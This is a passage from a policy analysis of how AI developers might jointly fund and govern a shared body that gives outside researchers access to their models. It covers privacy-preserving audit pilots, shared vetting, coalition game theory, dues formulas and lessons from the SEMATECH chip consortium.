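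By the end of the first phase in November 2023, four outside researchers had queried data at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the video site Dailymotion. LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data available, each recording the top post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the privacy software. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. A professional network and a video site are too different for this to show whose algorithm is fairer, and none of the findings in that summary concern extremism. But the researchers did get answers from both companies' internal records without holding the data.

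Twitter was a founding partner but did not host a pilot in this phase. At the launch, its head of legal, policy and trust called the work a "key building block" for research on algorithms (RNZ, 2022). Elon Musk bought the company the following month, which may explain why it hosted no pilot. DPMC also observed in 2023 that layoffs across the industry were reducing resources for new initiatives.

The pilots covered two platforms and four researchers, too few to support OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. OpenMined also cautions in the same case study that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without its help. The company being studied still reviews the code, sets the budget and decides which data to load, so a slow reviewer or a tiny budget can frustrate a study just as a low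 rate limit can.

The Initiative has not yet become a permanent service. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) says the participants would like to build a global research network in future phases. The Christchurch Call is now a foundation independent of the New Zealand government. Carnegie's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* records a two-year grant from March 2026 for work that includes tools to counter algorithmic radicalisation.

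OpenMined has since applied the software to AI models. It first rehearsed with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, using GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test on one of its own closed models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure enclaves. These are protected parts of a computer whose contents even its owner cannot read. The testers never saw the weights, and Google never saw their questions or the model's answers.

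This is the most promising design for a pooled scheme's secure rooms because each company can keep its model on computers it already trusts, while the access body supplies common software and rules. So far it has covered only one company and one lightweight model from an older generation. The testers only asked the model questions and scored its answers, which is much simpler than examining a model's inner workings.

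### Shared vetting as a starting point

Rival developers would have to give up less to share vetting than to share anything else, since none of them has to reveal anything about its models. The access body checks each applicant once, including whether they can keep sensitive material safe, and every member relies on the result. If 500 teams a year each apply to four developers and a check takes three hours, separate vetting takes 6,000 hours of staff time and shared vetting takes 1,500, which saves about two and a half full-time jobs.

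Developers already do this kind of checking on their own. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies security researchers before letting them use more permissive models but covers only cybersecurity. A shared check could cover more fields and be stricter for deeper access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a similar scale, from anonymous use of simple systems to use of the most capable ones by vetted organisations.

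Vetting does not stop every leak, as Meta learned with LLaMA, so members will want to know who is responsible when a researcher the body approved causes harm. If this is unclear, each company's lawyers will repeat the vetting, and the savings from sharing it will disappear. The agreement should assign responsibility before researchers apply.

A more troubling objection is that one refusal could shut a researcher out everywhere. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects one genuine applicant in ten, and four companies decide independently. A team that needs only one of the four models has a one in 10,000 chance of being rejected by all of them, but a one in ten chance of being rejected by a single shared reviewer. A team that needs all four models has about a 66% chance of approval from four separate reviewers, and a 90% chance from a shared one. Shared vetting therefore helps the comparative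 studies that are a pooled scheme's main attraction, but hurts researchers who could use any of the models. The harm is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because real reviewers don't decide independently. An applicant from an obscure university, for example, may worry all four for the same reason.

The scheme can reduce that harm further by making only approvals binding. Members would accept anyone the body approves, but each could still admit someone it rejected. The body would give applicants written reasons and have different reviewers hear appeals. It would keep refusals confidential except in cases such as a forged identity, where other companies need a warning. This would also make the arrangement look less like a joint refusal to deal, which is an antitrust risk.

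If members pool only the vetting of researchers, a developer could join, endorse the common standard and still give no access to the researchers who pass it. The members should therefore also accept at least one modest access duty from the start, such as providing higher rate limits and permission to test safeguards on released models, with a deadline for opening each approved account.

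## Calculating which developers would pay

Developers will pay for a shared access body if enough of the benefit comes back to them. Suppose eight developers are considering one that would cost $30 million a year, about ten times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. Each dollar the body spends is worth something to every developer, because it helps them fix flaws, avoid scandals and deal more easily with regulators. All the figures in this example are imaginary.

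| Developers | Value of each dollar to each firm | Value of the whole scheme to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Four large firms | 40 cents | $12 million |
| Two middle-sized firms | 5 cents | $1.5 million |
| Two small firms | 2 cents | $0.6 million |

Each dollar spent on the scheme is worth $1.74 to the eight firms combined. They would get $52.2 million of benefit for $30 million, so the scheme is worth having even before counting any benefit to the public. But no firm gains by paying for it alone. A large firm would spend $30 million to gain $12 million, and the smaller firms would do far worse.

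### Three large firms pay and the fourth does not

The four large firms are A, B, C and D. If A and B split the bill, each pays $15 million and gains $12 million, a net loss of $3 million. If C joins them, each pays $10 million and still gains $12 million, so each is $2 million better off than with no scheme.

C cannot leave and rely on A and B to continue the scheme, because it would stop without C. Each dollar spent on the scheme brings A and B only 80 cents in combined benefits. Even if the middle-sized and small firms offered to help pay, the six remaining firms would get only 94 cents per dollar between them, so no way of splitting the bill would leave them all better off. C would save $10 million in dues but lose $12 million in benefits, so it stays. A and B stay for the same reason.

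D already gets a $12 million benefit without paying. If it joined, the four firms would pay $7.5 million each, and D's net benefit would fall to $4.5 million. The smaller firms also do better by not paying. A, B and C therefore form a stable coalition, a group that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

With a fixed budget, D's money would only reduce what the others pay, so D would join only if the members-only benefits were worth more to it than its dues of $7.5 million. If D's money instead made the scheme bigger, D would get back 40 cents of each dollar it paid, and members-only benefits would have to cover only the other 60 cents. For a middle-sized firm, they would have to cover 95 cents.

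The arithmetic does not determine which three firms pay, and each would prefer to be the one that doesn't. C may also suspect that D would rescue the scheme if C left, since D would rather pay $10 million for $12 million of benefit than have no scheme. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) describes the choice of whether to join a treaty as a game of chicken, in which each player holds out and hopes that the others give way.

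Suppose that the four firms decide separately, and that dues fall due only if at least three sign. Let *p* be the chance, in D's view, that any one of its rivals signs. By signing, D gains $2 million if exactly two rivals sign and $4.5 million if all three do. By staying out, it gains $12 million if all three sign and nothing otherwise. Signing is better when

2 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 4.5*p*³ > 12*p*³

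which simplifies to *p* < 4/9, or about 44%. Above that level, D is so confident that its rivals will pay that it prefers to stay out. If every firm signs with a probability of exactly 4/9, at least three of them sign only 23% of the time. Real companies would talk first, which should improve the odds, but talking also gives each of them a chance to hold out.

### The general rule

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the classic account of the free-rider problem, argues that small groups overcome it more easily than large ones. Olson called members-only benefits "selective incentives".

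The idea of a stable coalition comes from research on cartels, groups of firms that hold back production to keep prices high. A firm outside the cartel sells at the same high price without holding back, so it earns more than a member. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues called a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They proved that a cartel with both properties always exists among a finite number of firms with identical costs. The proof starts with one firm and adds others until the next would rather stay out. They also cite the economist George Stigler's observation that other firms will encourage someone arranging a merger in almost every way except by taking part.

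Barrett extended this reasoning to treaties, which no higher authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such agreements can do little when many countries share the problem. The 1998 paper gives a simple rule for identical participants. The number that pay is the smallest whole number above the cost of a contribution divided by the benefit it brings to each participant. In the example, each dollar contributed brings each large firm 40 cents. Since 1/0.4 is 2.5, three firms pay.

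For firms that differ, the rule has three parts:

- A group can fund the scheme if its members' values per dollar add up to more than $1.
- The group is stable if that sum falls to $1 or less when any one member leaves.
- An outsider joins if the members-only benefits are worth more to it than its dues, minus whatever its own dues add to the benefit it gets from the scheme.

The first part assumes that the members can agree on a split that leaves each of them better off. Agreement is harder when some members value the scheme much more than others.

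An awkward consequence of the rule appears when only the value to each large firm in the example changes.

| Value of a dollar to each large firm | Value to all eight firms | Large firms that pay | Each payer's dues | Each payer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 cents | $1.26 | Four | $7.5 million | $8.4 million |
| 40 cents | $1.74 | Three | $10 million | $12 million |
| 60 cents | $2.54 | Two | $15 million | $18 million |
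| $1.10 | $4.54 | One | $30 million | $33 million |

Fewer firms pay for the scheme as its value rises. Barrett reaches the same conclusion about treaties, and finds that every country takes part only when the total gain from cooperating is small. In one of the paper's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate because each contribution costs the contributing country 149 and gives every country 1, so each ends up ahead by 1.

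The number of members is therefore a poor measure of a joint fund's value. It matters more for an access scheme, because a developer that stays out may also withhold its models. Two developers could cover the whole bill, but researchers would still be unable to compare four companies' models if the others withheld theirs.

The three in the access example comes only from the 40 cents, but other models in this literature also arrive at three, for different reasons. d'Aspremont and colleagues give an example in which three is the only stable size for a cartel in any industry of four or more firms. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reviews a standard model of climate agreements in which at most three countries take part, whatever the costs and benefits, and notes that real agreements are often much larger than the theory predicts. *Participation Games and International Environmental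 Agreements* (Karp and Simon 2012) argues that economists' belief that these coalitions are small rests on particular worked examples.

Barrett points out that firms, unlike countries, can sign a contract that a court will enforce, as long as their cooperation is legal. A three-year contract would stop C from leaving after one year, although it could not make D sign.

The members could also choose how long the agreement lasts. In one of Harstad's models, a coalition with a member missing signs only a short agreement and waits for that country to return. Countries invest less in new technology under a short agreement, which also hurts the absent country and gives it less reason to stay away. Similarly, an access body funded for only one year would probably not build secure rooms, which would reduce the benefit D gets without paying. But A, B and C would lose out too, so the tactic makes sense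 only if D's membership is worth the wait.

A blunter method is to start the scheme only if all four large firms sign. D would then gain $4.5 million by signing and nothing by refusing. But if D refused, A, B and C could each gain $2 million by dropping the condition and going ahead. If, as Barrett assumes, parties who can renegotiate will not carry out a threat that hurts them all, D can safely ignore the condition.

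### What people do in the laboratory

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) ran an experiment with 164 participants at the University of Amsterdam to test whether people behave this way. One version closely resembles the choice facing the four large firms. In it, eleven groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points a round to keep or put into a common pot. Every point in the pot gave each of the four players 0.4 points, whether or not they had contributed.

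Before contributing, the players could form an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Each player first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to form it. The organisation went ahead only if they all agreed, and its members split the cost of 2 points.

As in the access example, an organisation needed three members to be worthwhile. Each of the three would earn 0.4 × 60 − 2/3, or about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The player who stayed out would earn 44. If all four joined, each would earn 31.5. Players who cared only about their own points would therefore form organisations of three.

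| Players willing to join | Rounds in which this happened | Share of those rounds in which the organisation went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 0% |
| Two | 34 | 3% |
| Three | 65 | 23% |
| Four | 114 | 69% |

When only three of the four players were willing to join an organisation, they usually gave up the extra points rather than let the fourth profit at their expense. Groups usually formed the organisation when all four were willing, and in the last five rounds they did so 94% of the time. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 included everyone. Players in this version put an average of 10.6 points into the pot, compared with 5.0 in groups that could not form an organisation.

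In another version, every player received 0.65 for each point in the pot, so two members were enough. Most organisations still included all four players. When only two or three players were willing to join, they formed an organisation about 37% of the time.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unfairness. In their model, a player's satisfaction falls by α for each point by which the others are ahead on average. A player with an α above 0.48 would reject the three-member organisation in the first version. The same formula works for the four large developers. A, B and C each gain $2 million while D gains $12 million, so D is $10 million ahead of each. Averaged over a firm's three rivals, the gap is $3.3 million, so A, B or C would refuse to pay if its α were above 0.6.

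The experiment casts doubt on the theory in two ways. Three firms may not go ahead even when they would profit, so a planner should not treat a three-member scheme as a safe fallback. But a condition that all four must sign may be more believable than Barrett's reasoning suggests, because people do sometimes reject a profitable deal that lets someone else avoid contributing. Such a condition raises both the chance of full membership and the risk that no scheme forms.

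Larger groups formed organisations much less often. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They set the payoffs so that an organisation containing a given share of the group was equally profitable at every group size. Organisations formed in 39% of rounds in groups of four, 15% in groups of eight and 11% in groups of twelve.

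About a fifth of players always voted against organisations that left a few people out, but nearly always voted for ones that included everyone. One such player could block the rest, and 77% of the groups of eight had at least one, compared with 42% of the groups of four. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports a third experiment, which also found that few players joined when the rules made members take full account of each other's benefits.

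Planners should therefore negotiate first with the four large firms, whose money determines whether the scheme can go ahead, and bring in the others later. They should also avoid giving every signatory a veto. With only three members, each still has a veto in practice, because the scheme stops if any of them leaves, so a fourth member is needed for it to survive a departure.

Laboratory players are a rough guide to how companies would behave. The players risked small sums of their own, and the software made members contribute automatically, but no contract can make developers provide model access automatically. A company's board may care less about fairness than a student would if the deal is profitable. But an executive who has to explain why the firm is paying for something that benefits a rival may find the unfairness just as hard to accept.

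### When a finding helps a rival more

The example so far assumes that D's gain doesn't harm A. But A and D sell competing products, so a finding that improves D's model may take customers from A.

*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models two competing firms that could train a shared AI model on their combined data without showing each other the data. The firm with less data always gains from pooling, but the firm with more data gains only if competition is fairly weak or the gap between them is small. The firm with less data can pay the other to take part, but this works only when competition is moderate, presumably because no payment is needed when competition is weak and none is large enough when it is fierce.

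Their formula for profit can also put a rough figure on the effect of rivalry. Let γ measure how easily customers switch between the two products, from 0 if the products are unrelated to 1 if they are interchangeable. A firm's profit rises with

(2 − γ²) × its own quality − γ × its rival's quality

At a γ of 0.9, a developer loses money on its own finding if the finding improves the rival's product more than about 1.3 times as much as its own. At 0.5, the finding would have to help the rival more than 3.5 times as much. If a finding improves both products equally, the finder still gains, but only 71% as much as it would by keeping the finding to itself at a γ of 0.5, and 24% as much at 0.9.

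Suppose the whole 40 cents in the access example came from better products, and rivals always improved by the same amount. At a γ of 0.5 the value to each large firm would fall to about 29 cents, and all four would have to pay. At 0.9 it would fall to about 10 cents, and no group would pay.

This probably overstates the damage. Part of the benefit of outside research is public trust, which all developers share, so A gains when D fixes its flaws. Rivalry reduces the value of findings that make a product more attractive, but perhaps not of those that prevent an industry-wide embarrassment. A shared body could make more of its members willing to pay by favouring studies of dangers that would embarrass all of them, such as models helping people make biological weapons.

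The model also suggests that the best-defended company is likely to hold out of a pool because, like the firm with more data, it may supply the findings that help its rivals most. It would join more readily if its lead were small. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic roughly fits, since each company's models did better on some tests and neither had an obvious lead to protect.

Meng and colleagues are more optimistic about what happens after firms join. In their model, both firms contribute all their data because doing so improves their own products. The model leaves out the staff time that access takes and the bad publicity it can bring, so members of an access scheme have more reason to hold back than the firms in the model.

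### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues treat cooperation between two AI companies as a choice under uncertainty. A company does better by cooperating when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

*p* is the chance that the other company cooperates. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. Each of the five conditions for cooperation changes one term. High trust raises *p*, a large shared upside raises *a*, low exposure raises *b*, a low advantage from cheating lowers *c*, and a large shared downside lowers *d*. In late 2026, shared upside and exposure are fairly favorable to cooperation, and the other three conditions are less so.

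Trust between developers is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of each other's models, but Anthropic has also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. More trust might not help, because, as Askell and colleagues note, it can reduce cooperation in games where each player prefers to do the opposite of the other. For example, once D is confident that A, B and C will pay, it would rather not pay.

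The shared benefit seems large enough for at least some companies to spend substantial sums. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, the same amount as D's dues in the example, to the Alignment Project, whose research its rivals can use. If OpenAI also valued each dollar of research at 40 cents, it got back $3 million that way, so goodwill or some other private benefit must have been worth at least $4.5 million.

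*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. These companies now give up less by admitting researchers, because they already have to admit auditors. If no dues were owed until at least three firms had joined the pool, no firm would risk paying alone, but each would still risk an embarrassing paper.

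The advantage from cheating is the most serious obstacle. D gets $12 million by staying out and $4.5 million by joining. Askell and colleagues expect the temptation to grow when the leading companies are closely matched, because a small saving of time or money can then change who is ahead. Staying out also saves time, because engineers who would have set up access for researchers can work on the next model instead.

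Gan models this race with illustrative numbers. Three competing labs take 18 months to complete the final stage of AI development, from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, whereas under a common rule they would take 69. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. If access works the same way, one developer's generosity would prompt only a limited response from the others. The White House accord does little to change this, since it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

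Developers would all lose a lot from a failure of AI safety in general, but little from the failure of an access scheme. In Gan's model, a catastrophe would wipe out every lab's potential gains, yet each lab considers only part of the risk it adds by moving faster. If an access scheme failed, the companies would still have their own testers and grant programmes, and now their auditors. The accord therefore lowers the cost of joining a scheme, but it also reduces what companies would lose without one.

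### What nobody has measured

The most important unknown is how much a dollar of outside research is worth to each developer, and small errors in that figure change the result. If the four large firms rely only on each other, two of them pay when the value is above 50 cents, three when it is between 33 and 50 cents, and all four when it is between 25 and 33 cents. Below 25 cents, they would need help from the smaller firms. A planner who guessed 40 cents when the true value was 30 would expect three firms to pay, but three could not sustain the scheme.

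The example also assumes that every dollar spent is worth the same. In practice the first few million would probably go to the most useful studies. If one company gained more than a dollar from each dollar spent on those studies, it would fund them by itself, which may be why several developers already run small programmes of their own. The shared scheme would then have to be judged only on the additional spending, which is worth less per dollar.

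Some other inputs are also guesses. Tests of a few kinds of attack give some idea of how often a flaw in one model also affects another, but they do not cover most of what researchers study. No one has put a dollar value on early notice of a flaw or on the right to advertise independent scrutiny, although the fourth firm's decision depends on them. The $30 million budget is a guess too, because no body of this kind has ever operated.

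A planner could get better figures by asking each large firm, in confidence, for the most it would pay if the other three paid the same amount. Firms have a reason to understate this amount, so a one-year pilot would be a useful check. Each member could record which flaws it repaired because of the pilot's studies and estimate what it would have cost to find them itself.

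## Splitting the bill between large and small developers

Once developers know roughly what an access body is worth to each of them, they have to agree on how much each will pay. In the access example, the $30 million scheme is worth $12 million a year to a large firm, $1.5 million to a middle-sized one and $0.6 million to a small one.

Large firms gain more in total because they have more revenue and reputation to protect. A scandal over an unsafe model does more damage to a company with hundreds of millions of users than to one with a few thousand business customers. But a large firm can also manage without the scheme because it can afford its own researcher programme, and several already run one. Small firms often can't afford their own. Suppose that vetting applicants, writing contracts and running a secure room costs $2 million a year, however few models researchers study. A firm that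 values the results at $0.6 million would not pay for all of that alone, but it might pay a modest share.

Joining is harder for small firms, though. Each member needs an engineer to set up research accounts and guard against leaks, a lawyer to check the terms, and someone to answer researchers' questions. If this staff time costs every firm $0.5 million a year, the cost equals 4% of a large firm's benefit and 83% of a small firm's.

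### Five dues rules

The eight firms could divide the $30 million in several ways. The table shows each firm's yearly dues in millions of dollars, excluding the cost of staff time.

| Rule | Large | Middle-sized | Small | Firms that would be better off with no scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | Middle-sized and small |
| In proportion to benefit | 6.90 | 0.86 | 0.34 | None |
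| In proportion, with a floor of 1 | 6.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Small |
| In proportion, with a cap of 6.5 | 6.50 | 1.43 | 0.57 | None |
| Large firms only | 7.50 | 0 | 0 | None |

Equal dues are simple, but they cost a small firm more than six times what the scheme is worth to it. If each firm instead pays in proportion to its benefit, every firm is better off, and the four large firms pay 92% of the total.

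A floor is meant to ensure that every member makes a serious contribution, and here it would cut each large firm's dues by $0.4 million if the small firms stayed. But the small firms would pay $1 million for $0.6 million of benefit, so they would leave. The large firms would then pay $7 million each, more than they paid without the floor.

A cap of $6.5 million cuts each large firm's dues by 6% and raises everyone else's by 66%. The smaller firms would still come out slightly ahead, paying 95% of their benefit in dues. They contribute so little of the total that they face a large increase even when the large firms get a small reduction.

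Charging the smaller firms nothing would cost each large firm only $0.6 million more than proportional dues would, and it would give the smaller firms less reason to free-ride by staying out.

Staff time strengthens the case for exempting small firms from dues. A small firm that paid $0.34 million in dues and spent $0.5 million on staff time would lose about $0.24 million a year, but without the dues it would gain $0.1 million. Alternatively, the access body could lend small members an engineer and a lawyer. Even at $1 million a year for the two small firms, this would add only about $0.23 million to each large firm's proportional dues. The reason to include the two small firms is to let researchers study their models, since their dues would cover just 2% of the budget.

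### Why large members tend to pay more than their share

When nobody can force a group's members to pay, the large ones usually pay more than their share of the benefit. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains why with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which both benefit from whatever either spends on defence.

In an invented example, a unit of defence costs either country 42. The first unit is worth 90 to Big Atlantis and each further unit is worth 10 less than the one before, while every unit is worth half as much to Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy five units and Little Atlantis one. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis benefits from its partner's five units, and a sixth is worth only 20 to it, so it buys nothing. It gets a third of the total benefit and pays none of the cost. The alliance also buys too little. A sixth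 unit would be worth 60 to the two countries together and a seventh 45, but each is worth less than 42 to either country alone, so neither country buys them.

Olson and Zeckhauser note that the imbalance is less extreme in practice, because a country that gets free defence is in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on more defence. They tested for the imbalance in NATO's 1964 budgets. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9% of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. The pattern was loose, with a rank correlation between size and defence effort of about 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7% and accounts for about half of the mismatch. Zeckhauser later wrote that the pattern had held in many other settings, such as the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep production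 cuts to keep prices up.

The access example has the same imbalance if firms contribute voluntarily. In the stable coalition, three large firms pay the whole bill and get 69% of the benefit. A dues formula that all eight firms sign would correct this, but the smaller firms have little reason to sign. Olson and Zeckhauser give all-out war as an exception, because countries then value defence so much that they keep up their own spending even when an ally increases its own, as Britain did after the United States mobilised. After a serious AI accident, small developers might be similarly willing to pay, though planners could hardly count on it.

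### Paying dues in model access

A firm short of cash could pay part of its dues by giving researchers access to its models. The scheme would then need a way to value that access.

Crediting API access at list price would favour the firms with the cheapest computing. If a large firm owes $6.9 million and pays half in API credits that cost it 40 cents on the dollar, it meets a $3.45 million obligation for $1.38 million. A small developer that rents its computers at higher prices would save much less. The body also needs cash, because it cannot pay salaries in credits. If it needs $12 million of its $30 million in annual dues as cash, members can pay at most 60% of their dues in kind.

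Crediting each completed project at a fixed price would be fairer. At $100,000 a project, a small firm could pay off $340,000 with four projects. But researchers choose which models to study, and many will prefer the most widely used ones, so a small firm could owe money because too few researchers chose its model. The scheme could let the firm carry the debt into the next year, or count its offer of access as payment if the offer met the minimum specification.

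It is harder to decide what developers of open-weight models should pay. They already give researchers the deepest access for free, so they can reasonably object to paying into the scheme as well. The other members can reply that researchers would have those models with or without the scheme. One compromise is to give open-weight developers credit for something new, such as running their models on their own computers for university teams that cannot afford the hardware.

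### How SEMATECH set its dues

In 1987, fourteen US chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Motorola, set up the research consortium SEMATECH because they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. It spent roughly $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid just under half. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member had to pay 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million for firms with sales below $100 million and a maximum of $15 million for those with sales above $1.5 billion.

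Chip makers spent an average of 12.3% of their sales on research in 1989. The table compares the dues with what firms of three sizes would have spent on research at that rate.

| Yearly chip sales | Dues | Share of sales | Share of a typical research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% | 41% |
| $250 million | $2.5 million | 1% | 8% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% | 4% |

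SEMATECH needed a special rule for companies that made chips only for their own products. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, explains that a member that made electronic equipment could pay dues based on the value of the chips it bought instead of those it sold. An access scheme would face a similar problem with Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and would owe little if dues depended on AI sales. Dues for such firms might be better based on their spending on computing for AI.

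GAO also found that a member's dues generally determined how many engineers it could send to work at SEMATECH. In September 1989 the number ranged from 3 to 27 per company. Some executives said that SEMATECH's methods spread most easily through personal contact, so the members that paid most probably also learned most.

Small firms disliked these terms. Irwin and Klenow report that executives at many of them said they could neither pay the dues nor spare their best engineers for a year or more, and that these firms might have had little influence over the research even as members. T.J. Rodgers, the founder of Cypress Semiconductor, became the best-known critic. Rodgers (2025) still maintains in *Semiconductor Subsidies?* that SEMATECH set its dues too high for Cypress to join.

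In testimony to Congress that he published as *High-Tech Hoax*, Rodgers described Cypress as a $250 million company. At that size it would have paid about $2.5 million, the same 1% of sales as much larger members. He also objected to government subsidies on principle, so he might have refused to join even at a lower price.

Irwin and Klenow's model of SEMATECH also suggests that dues alone did not keep firms out. In the model, a member benefits from its own research plus

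(1 + λ) × θ × the members' total dues

Here λ is the government's contribution per dollar of dues, about 1 in this case, and θ is how much of its own research the member can replace with a dollar of SEMATECH's. With dues of about $100 million a year, a firm that paid the $1 million minimum would break even if each dollar SEMATECH spent replaced half a cent of the firm's own research. A firm that paid the $15 million maximum would need 7.5 cents. If θ were the same for every firm, all but the smallest should have wanted to join. Most did not, which suggests that SEMATECH's research was less useful to them. Irwin and Klenow think θ may be higher for large firms because they have more control over the research.

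An access body could have the same problem. If its studies mostly concern chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, a developer of specialised AI models for businesses might turn down even a cheap membership. The body could reserve a share of its projects for topics that smaller members choose.

### Who left, and what happened to research spending

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing better ways to make chips to funding equipment makers, and none is on record as blaming the dues. Spending on projects with equipment makers had grown from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. Motorola later made a similar complaint about changed priorities, according to Tech Monitor, which also reported that members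 were reluctant to share proprietary information with competitors.

Semiconductor Digest reported that Samsung and LG, both large firms, stayed out of SEMATECH's international successor because of financial difficulties. The organisation kept its dues secret, but its budget of about $80 million averaged $5.3 million for each of its 15 members.

Irwin and Klenow also examined how membership affected companies' own research spending. Members' total spending should have risen if SEMATECH mainly committed them to research that would benefit the whole industry, and fallen if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work. The study compared 71 US chip companies between 1970 and 1993, but included only six SEMATECH members because the data covered only firms whose main business was chips. Membership appeared to reduce research spending by about 1.4% of sales. For 1991 that came to roughly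 $300 million, or 9% of what the industry would otherwise have spent. They concluded that members had shared work they would otherwise have duplicated.

That figure is less certain than it looks. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reworked the analysis and found substantial errors, including two sets of results with their headings swapped. After adding 46 companies and five more years of data, they still found that members spent somewhat less, but the estimates were very imprecise. They also pointed out that sharing can increase research, because if two firms split the cost of the early stages, a later project that neither could justify alone may become worthwhile for both.

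Members did value what they were getting. After the federal subsidy ended in 1996, they paid in more than they had before.

If developers reacted to an access scheme in the same way, they would shrink their own researcher programmes after joining. Cutting only duplicated vetting and paperwork would do little harm, but researchers would be worse off if a developer paid its dues and then cancelled the free credits it used to give. The scheme could ask members to report what they spend on outside researchers before they join and, for two or three years, not to cut the part that reaches researchers.

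### Do shared bodies raise small rivals' costs?

Olson and Zeckhauser expect small members to free-ride on large ones, but small firms often suspect that large companies support shared rules because the rules hurt their rivals more. A safety requirement that costs every developer $2 million a year would take up 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $20 million. The large company could even gain if some of its rivals' customers switched to it.

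An access body could have this effect without charging high dues. Its minimum specification might require security that only a large firm can afford. Customers and regulators might also treat membership as proof that a developer is safe, so a small firm that stayed out would lose contracts.

SEMATECH's history gives the charge some support. The consortium helped equipment makers develop new machines, and its by-laws at first barred them from selling those machines to non-members for a year. Rodgers recalls that Cypress engineers were turned away from an advanced machine at a trade show because of the rule. Irwin and Klenow explain that the delay was meant to discourage free-riding, but it held back American firms that could not afford to join as well as those that chose not to. SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone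 else.

Companies outside SEMATECH may have benefited too. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan that found some sign of this in how share prices moved when the consortium announced technical results. Cypress itself grew to $2.8 billion in revenue by 2018. An early look at published research would also matter less to competitors than a year's head start on machinery, though early notice of flaws could put small rivals at a greater disadvantage.

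The simplest reply to this criticism is a sliding scale of dues. SEMI (2019), a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, charged its voting members from $670 for a start-up to $22,150 for a company with more than $2.5 billion in revenue. The highest fee was 33 times the lowest, compared with 20 times under proportional dues in the access example. A sliding scale makes dues affordable but doesn't reduce the staff time that joining takes.

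SEMI also offers cheaper memberships without a vote. But small chip makers complained that they would have had little influence over SEMATECH, and a member without a vote has even less. An access body could let non-voting members comment on the specification before it takes effect, and require a written answer to each objection.

The third reply is to let small developers use the body's services without paying dues. A start-up could copy the standard contract, accept researchers whom the body has vetted and get reports of flaws in its model. This reply answers the charge most fully, because the start-up gets most of what it needs to compete. It also gives up some of the members-only benefits that persuade other developers to pay. That seems tolerable if the offer covers only firms below a published revenue limit, because they would contribute very little anyway.

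### What smaller developers have said

Smaller developers have said more about regulation than about sharing the cost of research. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It notes that some competitors have objected to the large companies' calls for regulation, and cites a post by Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, about who gets to define the rules for AI. We can't tell from that dispute whether Cohere would join an access scheme. Open-weight developers do not appear to have taken a public position on paying into one, perhaps because nobody has invited them to join.

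The large companies' current plans are unlikely to reassure small developers. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would follow the model of FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body even before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to do business with the public. A voluntary AI body could not require membership, but a small developer might reasonably worry that customers would.

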